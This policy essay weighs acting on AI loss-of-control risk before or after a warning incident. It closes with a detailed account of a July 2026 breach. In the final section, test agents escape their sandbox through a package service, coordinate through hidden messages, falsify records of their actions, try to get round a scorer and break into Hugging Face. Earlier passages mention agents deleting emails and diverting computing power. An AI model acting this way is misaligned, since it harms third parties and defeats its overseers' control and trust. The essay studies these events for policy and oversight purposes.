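# Acting on AI risk before or after a warning incident, and how to set the thresholds

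## The decision and the terms it is made in

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build general-purpose AI systems that write, reason and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. Engineers call a system that works this way an agent. Criminals already use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail. Other harms have not happened, and experts disagree about whether they will. The gravest is an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes and that nobody can stop. Precautions against this cost money now, so anyone with authority over the technology has to decide whether to pay for them before or after a serious incident.

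The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm, because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly.

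The dilemma became practical in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to break into computers escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents compromised parts of the platform between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, and it told the public on 21 July. The incident gave legislators and boards a concrete example of something they had so far discussed in the abstract, though it was not a catastrophe.

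### Acting early, committing to a trigger, or waiting

A legislature, a regulator or a company board can act before any serious incident, but it must then accept the burden of its measures immediately and choose them while the danger is still partly guesswork. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July 2026, mostly takes this approach. AI developers would have to undergo audits scaled to their revenue and resources, and a new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Some early duties are already in force elsewhere. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most capable systems to identify, respond to and report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control.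 The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI classes loss of control as a risk that companies have to assess and mitigate (both are described in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, 2025).

Alternatively, the decision-maker can decide now and act later, by committing to a specific measure if a specific condition is met. People who work on AI policy call this an if-then commitment. Most of the burden comes only if the condition is met, although somebody has to build and maintain the means of acting in the meantime. A current example is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it after determining that a "covered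 incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and a "loss-of-control scenario". Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and that officials would have no switch of their own.

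The draft bill is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face breach, so the sponsors had a text before the public knew about the agents. The press nevertheless treated the bill as a reaction to the breach. It is also unclear whether the breach would have counted as a covered incident, because the definition excludes anything that happens within "structured testing", and the agents were taking a test when they attacked a real company.

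The remaining course is to wait and respond to whatever happens. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress cannot rush AI legislation, and a day later President Trump dismissed calls from AI company leaders for a slower pace, as WLRN reported. Waiting has few drawbacks at first, and the eventual response can fit a real event instead of an imagined one. Even this course needs some rules beforehand, because an agency cannot respond to an incident it has not been told about. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) therefore proposes that companies notify the government within 24 hours of discovering an incident, after which an agency would coordinate containment if necessary.

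A company board has the same choice on a smaller scale. It can pay for stronger isolation before testing its next model, promise to halt a training run if a test gives a particular result, or carry on and fix problems after they occur.

### Threshold, trigger and lead time

How long one can safely wait depends on how long the response takes, and flood forecasters have precise terms for this. The American Meteorological Society's *Flood stage* entry defines flood stage as an "arbitrarily fixed and generally accepted" height on a river gauge, commonly the one at which the river starts to overflow its banks or damage property. Officials start work before the water reaches flood stage. The National Weather Service's *Action Stage* is the level at which the service or one of its partners has to begin preparing for possible flooding. The American Meteorological Society's *warning stage* is the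 level at which warnings have to go out for people to take precautions before the flood.

Suppose that a town floods when the gauge reads 6 metres, that evacuating it takes ten hours, and that the river in its fastest floods rises 20 centimetres an hour. The river can then rise 2 metres while people are leaving, so the evacuation has to start at 4 metres. Six metres is the threshold, 4 metres the trigger, and ten hours the lead time:

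trigger = threshold − (rate of rise × lead time)

If the river begins to rise twice as fast, the trigger drops to 2 metres, although nothing about the town or its flood level has changed.

For AI, a threshold is the level of a measured quantity at which decision-makers judge the situation unacceptable without further measures. The quantity might be a score on a test of hacking ability, or the damage a system has done. Like flood stage, the threshold is partly a convention, because people have to agree on it. The trigger is the earlier level at which work on a measure must start for the measure to be ready when the threshold is reached. The lead time is the time from the decision to act until the measure works.

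By these definitions, the 10 deaths and $100 million in the AI Kill Switch Act are thresholds, because the damage is done by the time they are reached. Under another clause, the Secretary is to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, on evidence of a "credible risk" of a covered incident, which is much closer to a trigger. The bill also has a lead time, since the Secretary would have 90 days after enactment to write the rule on shutdown capability and companies would then need time to comply. Other measures take far longer, so their triggers have to come earlier. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that if the risk of losing control is substantial, dealing with it will require substantial advance work, both on unsolved technical problems and on the capacity to evaluate and govern AI systems.

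### Warning events and loss of control

A warning event is an incident that reveals a larger danger while leaving time to act on it. Most writers call this a "warning shot", but they disagree about how much harm the term implies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a limited disaster, a "Chernobyl moment" for AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists more candidates, some of which need not hurt anyone, such as an AI system that slowly accumulates resources or one that tries and fails to do something its makers did not want.

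The broader usage seems more useful for this decision, because a warning is valuable for the time it leaves to act. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that, other things equal, warning shots are better early in AI development, when they are easier to control and researchers have longer to work out what they mean. But when a warning shot comes, nobody can tell how much time is left. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the Hugging Face breach a warning shot. One of the breach's independent investigators agreed on the blog Planned Obsolescence and added that it might be the last.

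Loss of control needs a more careful definition, because the definition determines which events count. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts that definition in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* to focus on catastrophes. Journalists use the term more loosely; DW, for example, wrote that OpenAI had lost control of its agent. A workable definition for setting thresholds, between these two, is a situation in which an AI system acts outside its authorised scope and its operators cannot promptly stop it.

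The Hugging Face breach fits this middle definition. The internet access that led to the intrusion began on 8 July, and OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July. The breach does not fit the strict definition, because OpenAI put initial containment measures in place the day after it noticed the activity. It would therefore not have triggered a law that used the strict definition as its threshold.

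### What containment covers, and who pays

Containment can mean testing a system in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it should be unable to reach the internet or the developer's own network. Isolation requires engineering effort, slows work and sometimes makes the test less useful. OpenAI had let its agents fetch software packages through an internal service because some tasks required them, and the agents got out through that service. When isolation fails, some of the harm falls on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face.

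A company can restrict a system already in use by slowing it down, disabling one of its capabilities, cutting off some users, going back to an earlier version or withdrawing it. The company then loses revenue, and its customers lose a service they may have built their work around. The public can lose as well. Bengio and colleagues point out that keeping AI out of critical environments may reduce its benefits, while letting it in may increase the risk if the safeguards prove inadequate.

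In an emergency, containment can also mean shutting down the infrastructure on which an AI system runs. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes of severity. Class 0 stays within a single facility, such as one data centre. Class 1 reaches cloud regions, communications networks and autonomous robots. Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including electric power and industrial production, and it would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. A Class 2 shutdown would harm nearly everyone, including people who have never used AI, and the harm might last a long time, because switching systems back on before the threat is gone would recreate the original danger.

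### False alarms and misses

Any rule for acting on a measurement can fail in two ways. A false alarm is an event or reading that triggers costly action even though no catastrophe was coming. A miss is a real danger that triggers action too late or not at all.

Suppose that over the years the river in the earlier town example reaches 4 metres 100 times and goes on to flood the town 20 of those times. With the trigger at 4 metres, every evacuation finishes in time, but 80 are unnecessary. Tired of this, the council raises the trigger to 5 metres, which the river reaches only 40 times, and unnecessary evacuations fall to 20. But a fast flood covers the last metre in five hours, half the time that people need to leave. If 8 of the 20 floods are that fast, the water arrives 8 times while people are still in the town. The higher trigger avoids 60 false alarms but causes 8 misses. Lowering it to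 4 metres again would prevent those misses and bring back the false alarms.

Moving the trigger cannot reduce both errors, but other changes can. With a better forecast, the town could tell which rises will become floods. Faster evacuation would also help. If the town could evacuate in five hours, the trigger at 5 metres would miss none of these floods. This is a good reason to prepare a measure well before deciding whether to use it.

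OpenAI's error before the breach was a miss. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company overlooked or failed to act on several signs of trouble. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research environment. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to be stopped. Two weeks later, agents were inside Hugging Face. The advice looks bad now, but how bad it was at the time depends on how many similar alerts come to nothing, and suspicious network activity is more or less expected in a test of hacking ability. A stricter rule would have stopped this run, and probably many harmless ones.

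The wording of a law, like the level of a threshold, can shift the balance between missed dangers and false alarms. The AI Kill Switch Act defines a loss-of-control scenario as any case outside testing in which a covered system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This definition would catch a dangerous agent early but, read literally, would also catch many ordinary malfunctions. The bill relies on a separate requirement that any order be proportionate to the incident to keep the response to those malfunctions small.

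Where to set the level therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. The National Weather Service issues flood warnings and advisories when confidence in the event exceeds 80%. That cut-off would be hard to defend for a danger in which a single miss might be irreversible, so there is a strong case for taking the least disruptive measures against AI risks on much weaker evidence. That case does not extend to the most disruptive measures. Gruetzemacher favours automatic circuit-breakers for accidental incidents, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls, but considers them generally unsuitable for Class 2 shutdowns, where a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. Those shutdowns should wait for very high confidence and authorisation at the highest political level. Gruetzemacher also concedes that such confidence may be unlikely to come quickly, which leaves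 the most drastic form of containment at the greatest risk of coming too late.

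## The arguments for waiting and the replies to them

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has been a sceptic in the AI risk debate since the late 2000s. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he said that AI would be a large part of the world when it arrived and would then deserve a fair amount of effort. But he objects to making that effort before anyone has seen the systems they are trying to control.

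Hanson's main reason for waiting is that people will know more later. In 2019 nobody could say how engineers would design advanced AI, how companies would sell it or how it would fit into the economy, and Hanson thinks people seldom anticipate problems usefully until they have a concrete design to examine. He asked his interviewers to imagine giving someone in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war or police intrusion into private life, when that person would have had nothing concrete to examine.

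Waiting also saves resources. Hanson wrote in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later. He expects concrete signs of trouble to appear before it is too late to respond. He also worries that if experts raise the alarm long before the problem is acute, the public will dismiss their warnings as scaremongering and ignore them when they matter.

This still allows for preparation. When the interviewers asked about building a field of AI safety research in advance, Hanson replied that you only want to build a field just before you use it, so work should start when the time left roughly matches the time needed to build it. He therefore accepts the need for lead time but, in terms of the flood example, disputes how high the river is.

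### The premise of gradual, dispersed progress

Hanson's conclusion assumes that many competing suppliers sell AI systems of similar ability at similar prices, that those abilities grow no faster than customers can make use of them, and that people deal with most problems as they appear. Under these conditions, a misbehaving AI can do only limited damage. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would notice quickly and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies, but Hanson compares this to a coup by human managers or officers, a danger that existing institutions mostly handle. Where a runaway system might hurt bystanders, as a self-driving car could, he would rely on liability insurance.

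The opposing picture comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who once shared a blog with Hanson. In Yudkowsky's scenario, which both men call "foom", a single AI system suddenly acquires such powerful general abilities that it overwhelms everyone else before they can react. Hanson agrees that early work would make sense if this were likely. He explains the difference through "lumpiness", the degree to which progress comes in a few big jumps. Suppose that advanced AI is on average 200 years away. If it could arrive in one jump at any time, the chance of its arriving next year is

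1 / 200 = 0.5%

and Hanson concedes that half a percent is high enough to do something about. If engineers instead have to assemble it from a great many small improvements, it will arrive perhaps 10% earlier or later than expected, between 180 and 220 years from now, and the chance for next year is practically zero.

He thinks innovation has historically come mostly through small improvements. Locomotives, for example, improved along a fairly smooth curve from about 1800. In 2019 he estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, and possibly several centuries.

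That timescale looks less plausible now, and the argument for saving resources depends on it. At 5% a year, a fund for AI safety would grow 131-fold in a century but by only 28% in five years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* describes how the public has repeatedly underestimated the pace of AI, starting when most people dismissed language models. Past underestimates do not prove that the pace will continue, but they make it hard to defend a plan that needs a century to work.

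The claim that progress is dispersed has held up better. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay that also opposes drastic early action, puts the gap between the best AI systems and publicly available ones at a few months at most. No single developer seems to be pulling away from the rest in the way the foom scenario predicts.

But gradual progress is safe only if people can respond faster than it moves, and a response that starts too late can fail even when progress is steady. The *Q&A* from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, uses a line from Hemingway to describe how loss of control would probably come: "Gradually, and then suddenly."

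A narrower weakness of the insurance argument is that it assumes the worst accidents will be fairly small, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. Hanson wrote that he is not especially threatened by other people losing control of their own firms, but Hugging Face was harmed when OpenAI failed to control its agents. Liability can cover an intrusion of that size, because the victim is still in business and somebody can put a price on the damage. Damage larger than the combined assets of the company and its insurers would go partly unpaid, and nobody would be left to claim after an extinction.

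Hanson's own standard may also now favour starting work on control. In 2022 he saw little point in planning how to control AI systems long before seeing how they do concrete tasks where loss of control matters, and he said that none of the systems of the day seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. Agents now do such tasks. *Rogue AI is already here* (2026), by Evitable founder David Krueger, describes three cases from three weeks of early 2026. One agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, another deleted a Meta safety director's emails while she repeatedly told it to stop, and a third diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The Hugging Face breach followed in July. None of these was a coup, but researchers can now study the working systems and actual failures that Hanson wanted to wait for.

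Hanson does not seem to have revisited the question. His blog, *Overcoming Bias*, has been mostly about culture and morality since mid-September 2026, and its one post about AI in that time, *Beware Othering AIs*, does not mention the breach. In it he compares people who distrust AI systems to people who regard foreigners as barbarians, and suggests that AIs, like children, can absorb human culture and eventually be free. Carlsmith, who does consider AI dangerous, answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* and agreed that people should be wary of control that goes wrong.

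This part of the disagreement is about values, so better forecasts of AI progress would not settle it. Someone who thinks of future AIs as descendants, entitled to change the world in their own way, wants to prevent fewer outcomes than someone who wants humans to stay in charge.

### Whether a warning would come, and whether people would act on it

Hanson expects to see trouble before it is too late. One reply is that the first serious incident could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. Most industries learn from disasters because people survive to rewrite the rules. *Preparing for a warning shot* associates this view especially with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If they are right, the evidence would come too late to act on, so all the work has to be done beforehand.

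The argument against waiting must explain why weaker systems would not reveal the danger first. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that a hostile and very capable system would have no reason to misbehave, and so reduce its owner's revenue, before its takeover had succeeded. Ordinary testing and customer complaints would therefore not expose it. The writer grants that this scenario also depends on abilities growing rapidly.

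The incidents of 2026 are evidence against the strictest version of this view, because AI systems with uneven abilities misbehaved in public while people could still stop them. *Preparing for a warning shot* makes a similar point about the unevenness of current systems and the possibility of a slow takeoff. But the incidents are weaker evidence than they seem, because they involve only systems that were caught. A system that successfully hid its intentions would not appear in the record. The incidents show that some warnings come early, but not that one will come before the worst danger.

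Yudkowsky also made an argument that applies even when the danger is visible. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for AGI* (2017) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work. It begins with a psychology experiment from the 1960s in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. Three quarters of the people who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is useful less because it tells people about a fire than because it lets them leave without looking foolish, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He predicted that AI would produce many warning signs but no such alarm, so people who waited for general agreement would wait until it was too late.

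This prediction has been fairly accurate. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by two sceptics of AI catastrophe after the Hugging Face breach, describes how alarming reports about agents are soon followed by "debunkings" that blame poor programming or bad security. Two informed people can both have the facts of an incident right and still disagree about whether it shows that AI is escaping control or that a company configured its software badly.

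Campaigners for a pause in AI development add that people might not recognise a warning. Suppose an AI running intensive-care equipment lets several thousand patients die because it has calculated that this reduces suffering and cost. The news would reach the public one hospital at a time, with one reporting a power failure and another a faulty update, while lawyers looked for explanations that protected their clients. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have made up their minds or stopped paying attention. On this view, a warning works only if people already know what such an event would mean, can quickly see that it has happened, and have some idea of what to do next.

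Events in 2026 give this some support. The newsletter *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several warning signs that it considers overlooked. One was JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that the security company Sysdig identified on 1 July as apparently the first to run automatically from end to end. Another was a series of AI-assisted attacks on the Mexican government between December 2025 and February 2026. Both were criminal uses of AI, so they are weak evidence about loss of control, but few people noticed either. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* attributes part of the difficulty to a worsening information environment that makes warnings harder to notice.

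Incidents in other fields have a mixed record of leading to action. Hanson's argument for waiting depends on danger signs appearing in time and on people then using them. The first condition is plausible for many dangers, but it does not guarantee the second, which takes work in advance. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* counts a warning shot as successful only if effective action follows. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares have come close to this position. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Will there be warning shots?* answers "Maybe" and adds that anyone who wants to use the warnings must prepare now. It notes that NASA could learn from the Apollo 1 fire because its engineers knew their rocket well enough to find out exactly what had gone wrong.

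So even a policymaker who shares Hanson's optimism about warning signs has a reason to spend some money now on investigating incidents and agreeing in advance which ones would matter.

### Risks that nobody can calculate

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to early action for a different reason. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they write that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from AGI is not meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate the predictions. An insurer can price house fires because thousands of houses burn every year, but a figure such as 10% for an AI catastrophe is a person's opinion rather than an observed frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

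Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They think it may transform society, but that people should not plan for it as if it were a separate species. They expect its economic effects to come slowly, since companies have to build products and reorganise their work before a new ability changes much.

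*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), by Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replies directly to the argument from uncertainty. Tokson points out that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities, although he concedes that AI is more uncertain than any of these. He recommends a rule called maximin, which means comparing the worst outcome of each policy and choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule is attractive because it needs no probabilities. If doing nothing could end in extinction and regulation could at worst cost a great deal of money, regulation is the maximin choice.

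Taken literally, maximin would require regulation even if the chance of extinction were one in a trillion, and would require it for any technology if someone could describe a frightening enough outcome. Tokson avoids this by limiting the rule to "nontrivial" risks. But deciding that a risk is nontrivial requires a rough estimate of its probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor question whether anyone can make one.

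Tokson does have an answer. He breaks the catastrophe into steps for which there are precedents, and multiplies:

P(extinction) = P(AI surpasses people) × P(its goals conflict with ours, if it does) × P(extinction, if both happen)

The evidence for the first step includes games and tests in which machines already beat people. The evidence for the second includes AI systems that found perverse ways to do their task, such as one that learned to "sort" data by deleting it. For the third, Tokson looks at what humans and invasive species have done to less capable animals.

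Multiplying the probabilities of the steps shows where people disagree, but it does not produce a dependable number. A careful person who gives each of the three steps a 10% chance arrives at 0.1%, while another who gives each step 90% arrives at 73%. We cannot tell who is closer by looking at chess programs or extinct birds. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such estimates are too uncertain to settle a policy by themselves, but that uncertainty does not justify treating the risk as zero. A government that declines to estimate a danger and does nothing about it has still made a decision, which is sensible only if the danger is small or the available measures are bad.

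The stronger case against early restrictions is therefore that the measures are bad. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which defends the "normal technology" view, calls a measure extraordinary, and in need of stronger justification, if it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens companies for what malicious users might do, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The essay compares attempts to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands with the control of nuclear weapons, which took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That control worked as well as it did because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, so a government that wanted to stop its spread would have to control the release of more and more models, and might end up deciding what researchers can publish. The essay favors investing in resilience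 instead, so that society can withstand misuse when it happens.

This is a serious argument about misuse, but it applies less well to loss of control. The Hugging Face breach involved no malicious customer and came out of OpenAI's own test. Requiring OpenAI to isolate its tests properly would burden the party responsible for the harm, and after July 2026 that harm is no longer hypothetical. Slow adoption offered no protection, because the agents did the damage during a test. The essay itself concedes that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology.

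The two sceptics in the *Breakthrough Journal* do not accept the case for catastrophe, and they see little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition. But they note that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, and they expect the necessary measures to be less sweeping than either side of the debate assumes. Someone can support stronger isolation of tests on those grounds without having an opinion about extinction.

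The remaining disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want to restrict freedom, while Tokson places it on those who want to continue with a technology that many experts call dangerous. An incident may bring their estimates closer together, but it cannot show which starting point is fairer.

### Early rules and the Collingridge dilemma

A rule made early may also lock in the wrong remedy. David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change its direction but do not know enough about its effects to say which direction is better. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe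 is the same problem with a technology that develops faster.

Both halves apply to AI. A developer can change a system before release with relatively little disruption, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can keep a copy and the developer can never withdraw every copy. Legislators who write rules early, however, have to choose something to measure, and they may choose badly. Some proposals apply to any system whose training cost or use of computing power exceeds a fixed amount. These figures are easy to check but can be poor measures of danger. If engineers later obtain the same abilities with less computation, the rule will not cover the systems it was written for.

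Hanson fears a worse outcome, in which regulation stops a technology altogether. He blames nuclear nightmare scenarios for rules that have kept nuclear power from most of its potential for seventy years, and he doubts that a society that slows AI could count on making the same progress later. In his view, the harm from a mistaken restriction includes the loss of everything people would have gained from the technology, which could be enormous.

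The Collingridge dilemma does not favour acting early or late, but it suggests asking how hard each mistake would be to undo. A legislature can put an expiry date on a law or have a regulator revise a technical limit every year, but it cannot recall published model weights. But laws are often harder to repeal than their sponsors expect, as Hanson argues about nuclear power, and a permanent licensing system would be harder to undo than a temporary one. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong. That advice counts equally against a sweeping permanent ban based on guesswork and against letting AI become indispensable in hospitals and power grids before anyone knows how to remove it.

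The two mistakes also hurt different people. Delaying AI harms those who would soon have benefited from better medicine or cheaper services, while developing it too quickly puts everyone at risk, including people who have no say. Weighing a likely loss of benefits against an unlikely but irreversible disaster is a moral choice as well as an empirical one.

### Waiting to restrict and waiting to require information

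When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most advanced AI, he said that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had told him that there was little scientific evidence of AI causing mass casualties. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that governments that demand strong evidence before they regulate may never obtain it, because much of it belongs to the companies they would regulate.

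Their example is Bing Chat, an assistant Microsoft announced in February 2023 that sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on their causes, so outside researchers could not learn from the case. Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet, since a written record of a known danger can be used against them in court. The evidence that reaches the public is skewed towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. A government that acts only on this evidence will tend to neglect new dangers.

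Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation. They found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article in favour of evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong. The point about who controls the evidence is stronger, because it would hold even if everyone were honest.

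Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how developers go about their work, as a nutrition-label requirement does for food companies. Ignorance about the risks can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they help reduce it.

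They propose 15 such rules, and the case for them doesn't depend on any particular danger being real. Developers would register their most advanced systems, have outsiders assess the risks, monitor the systems after release and report serious incidents. The law would protect employees who disclosed violations. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine of the rules in full and five in part, while the United States had only a government AI institute. California has since introduced incident reporting through Senate Bill 53.

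The arguments for waiting give little reason to delay measures that gather information, so separating these from other measures resolves much of the disagreement. Hanson wants to see concrete systems and failures before he plans, and incident reports would supply them. Narayanan and Kapoor object that there is no data for calibrating predictions. Mandatory testing would provide some, though not about extinction. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* places voluntary evaluations before release low on its scale of extraordinary measures and says that, done well, they could give defenders more time.

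Casper and colleagues make their proposal sound a little less burdensome than it is. They call the risk that a registration rule imposes unnecessary paperwork practically negligible, which is fair. But an independent assessment takes time and skilled people, and a small developer will feel the expense more than a large one. The two kinds of regulation can also overlap. If a company may not release a system until an assessor has finished, a process rule works as a temporary ban. Opponents worry that the information will be used to justify heavier regulation later, and it may well be. Casper and colleagues reply that legislators would then be acting on evidence, as the opponents asked.

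Reporting and testing can reveal a danger, but a regulator still needs a way to act on it. If nobody has built one by the time an incident report arrives, the regulator has to wait while someone does. The proposal by Casper and colleagues would require developers to document whether they have shutdown procedures. Maintaining the ability to shut a system down, as the AI Kill Switch Act would require, costs more than documentation, but it restricts nothing until someone orders a shutdown, and it would shorten the delay if a shutdown were needed.

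## What a single incident shows: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The Hugging Face breach is an unusually well-documented example of the failures Hanson wanted to wait for. OpenAI published a technical report on it, Hugging Face described it from the victim's side, and OpenAI let three outside investigators read the agents' working records. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

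### The test and the weeks before it

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous activity in its products and gave some agents enough computing budget to work for days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on public sale. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

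Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's developers had not intended this, but it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI later found 198 tasks that no model had ever solved.

The behaviour behind the breach had appeared two months earlier, in ordinary training. On 8 May an agent could not open the linked files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to reach the internet through the internal service for software packages, but failed. Four days later another agent needed a missing data file and left a note in the same service, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some had used what they learned there to get online, and an internal team at OpenAI saw part of this at the time.

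In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the package service, and on 4 July their traffic brought it down. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the vulnerability, replaced the service with a clean copy and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents had been exchanging messages, or why it mattered. Wiping the service removed the messages, but OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the messages were available. Agents running on that model were leaving messages again within about a day.

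### From a message board to Hugging Face

On 8 July agents reached the internet through another, previously unknown flaw in the package service. That night an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help where other agents would find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

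Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without hacking anything, and OpenAI's scoring would have accepted those flags. But agents had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and they inferred from it that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and fail them for not using the intended flaw. Although OpenAI had not set up that check, the agents spent the following days looking for a way around it, and broke into another company as part of that search.

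One agent with a very large budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to replace the target software with an easier version, and others tried to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contain a false command or result, though every case they found was a small test. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the results would be useful to the other agents.

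On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that had leaked onto the public internet. Early the next morning it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data, and by the afternoon agents were running their own commands on those servers. About 700 agents joined in. In under 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrative access across several groups of machines. According to OpenAI, agents ran code in 41 production server processes, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained private data and many more credentials.

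The attack faded largely by accident. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some unrelated process killed them, but nobody has established which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know whose it was. It found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. Its staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging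 Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, its staff followed up a separate alert about agents that had broken deep into OpenAI's own research systems. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same intruder.

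The victim detected the attack, but the developer did not until a week after it ended. This is the hardest fact in the record to dispute, and it doesn't depend on any theory of what goes on inside an AI model. Any plan that relies on a developer to notice trouble promptly and shut the model down has to account for this delay.

### What the agents were after

Agents like these write out their reasoning as they work, so investigators can look for stated motives. Wijk and colleagues took the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and had them classified by motive, allowing several motives for each. The motives included getting information about the scorer or access to it in 97 transcripts, finding solutions or other agents' attempts in 89, and helping other agents in 21. The scorer was the main motive in about 60% of transcripts, and solutions and past attempts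 were the main motive in roughly 30%.

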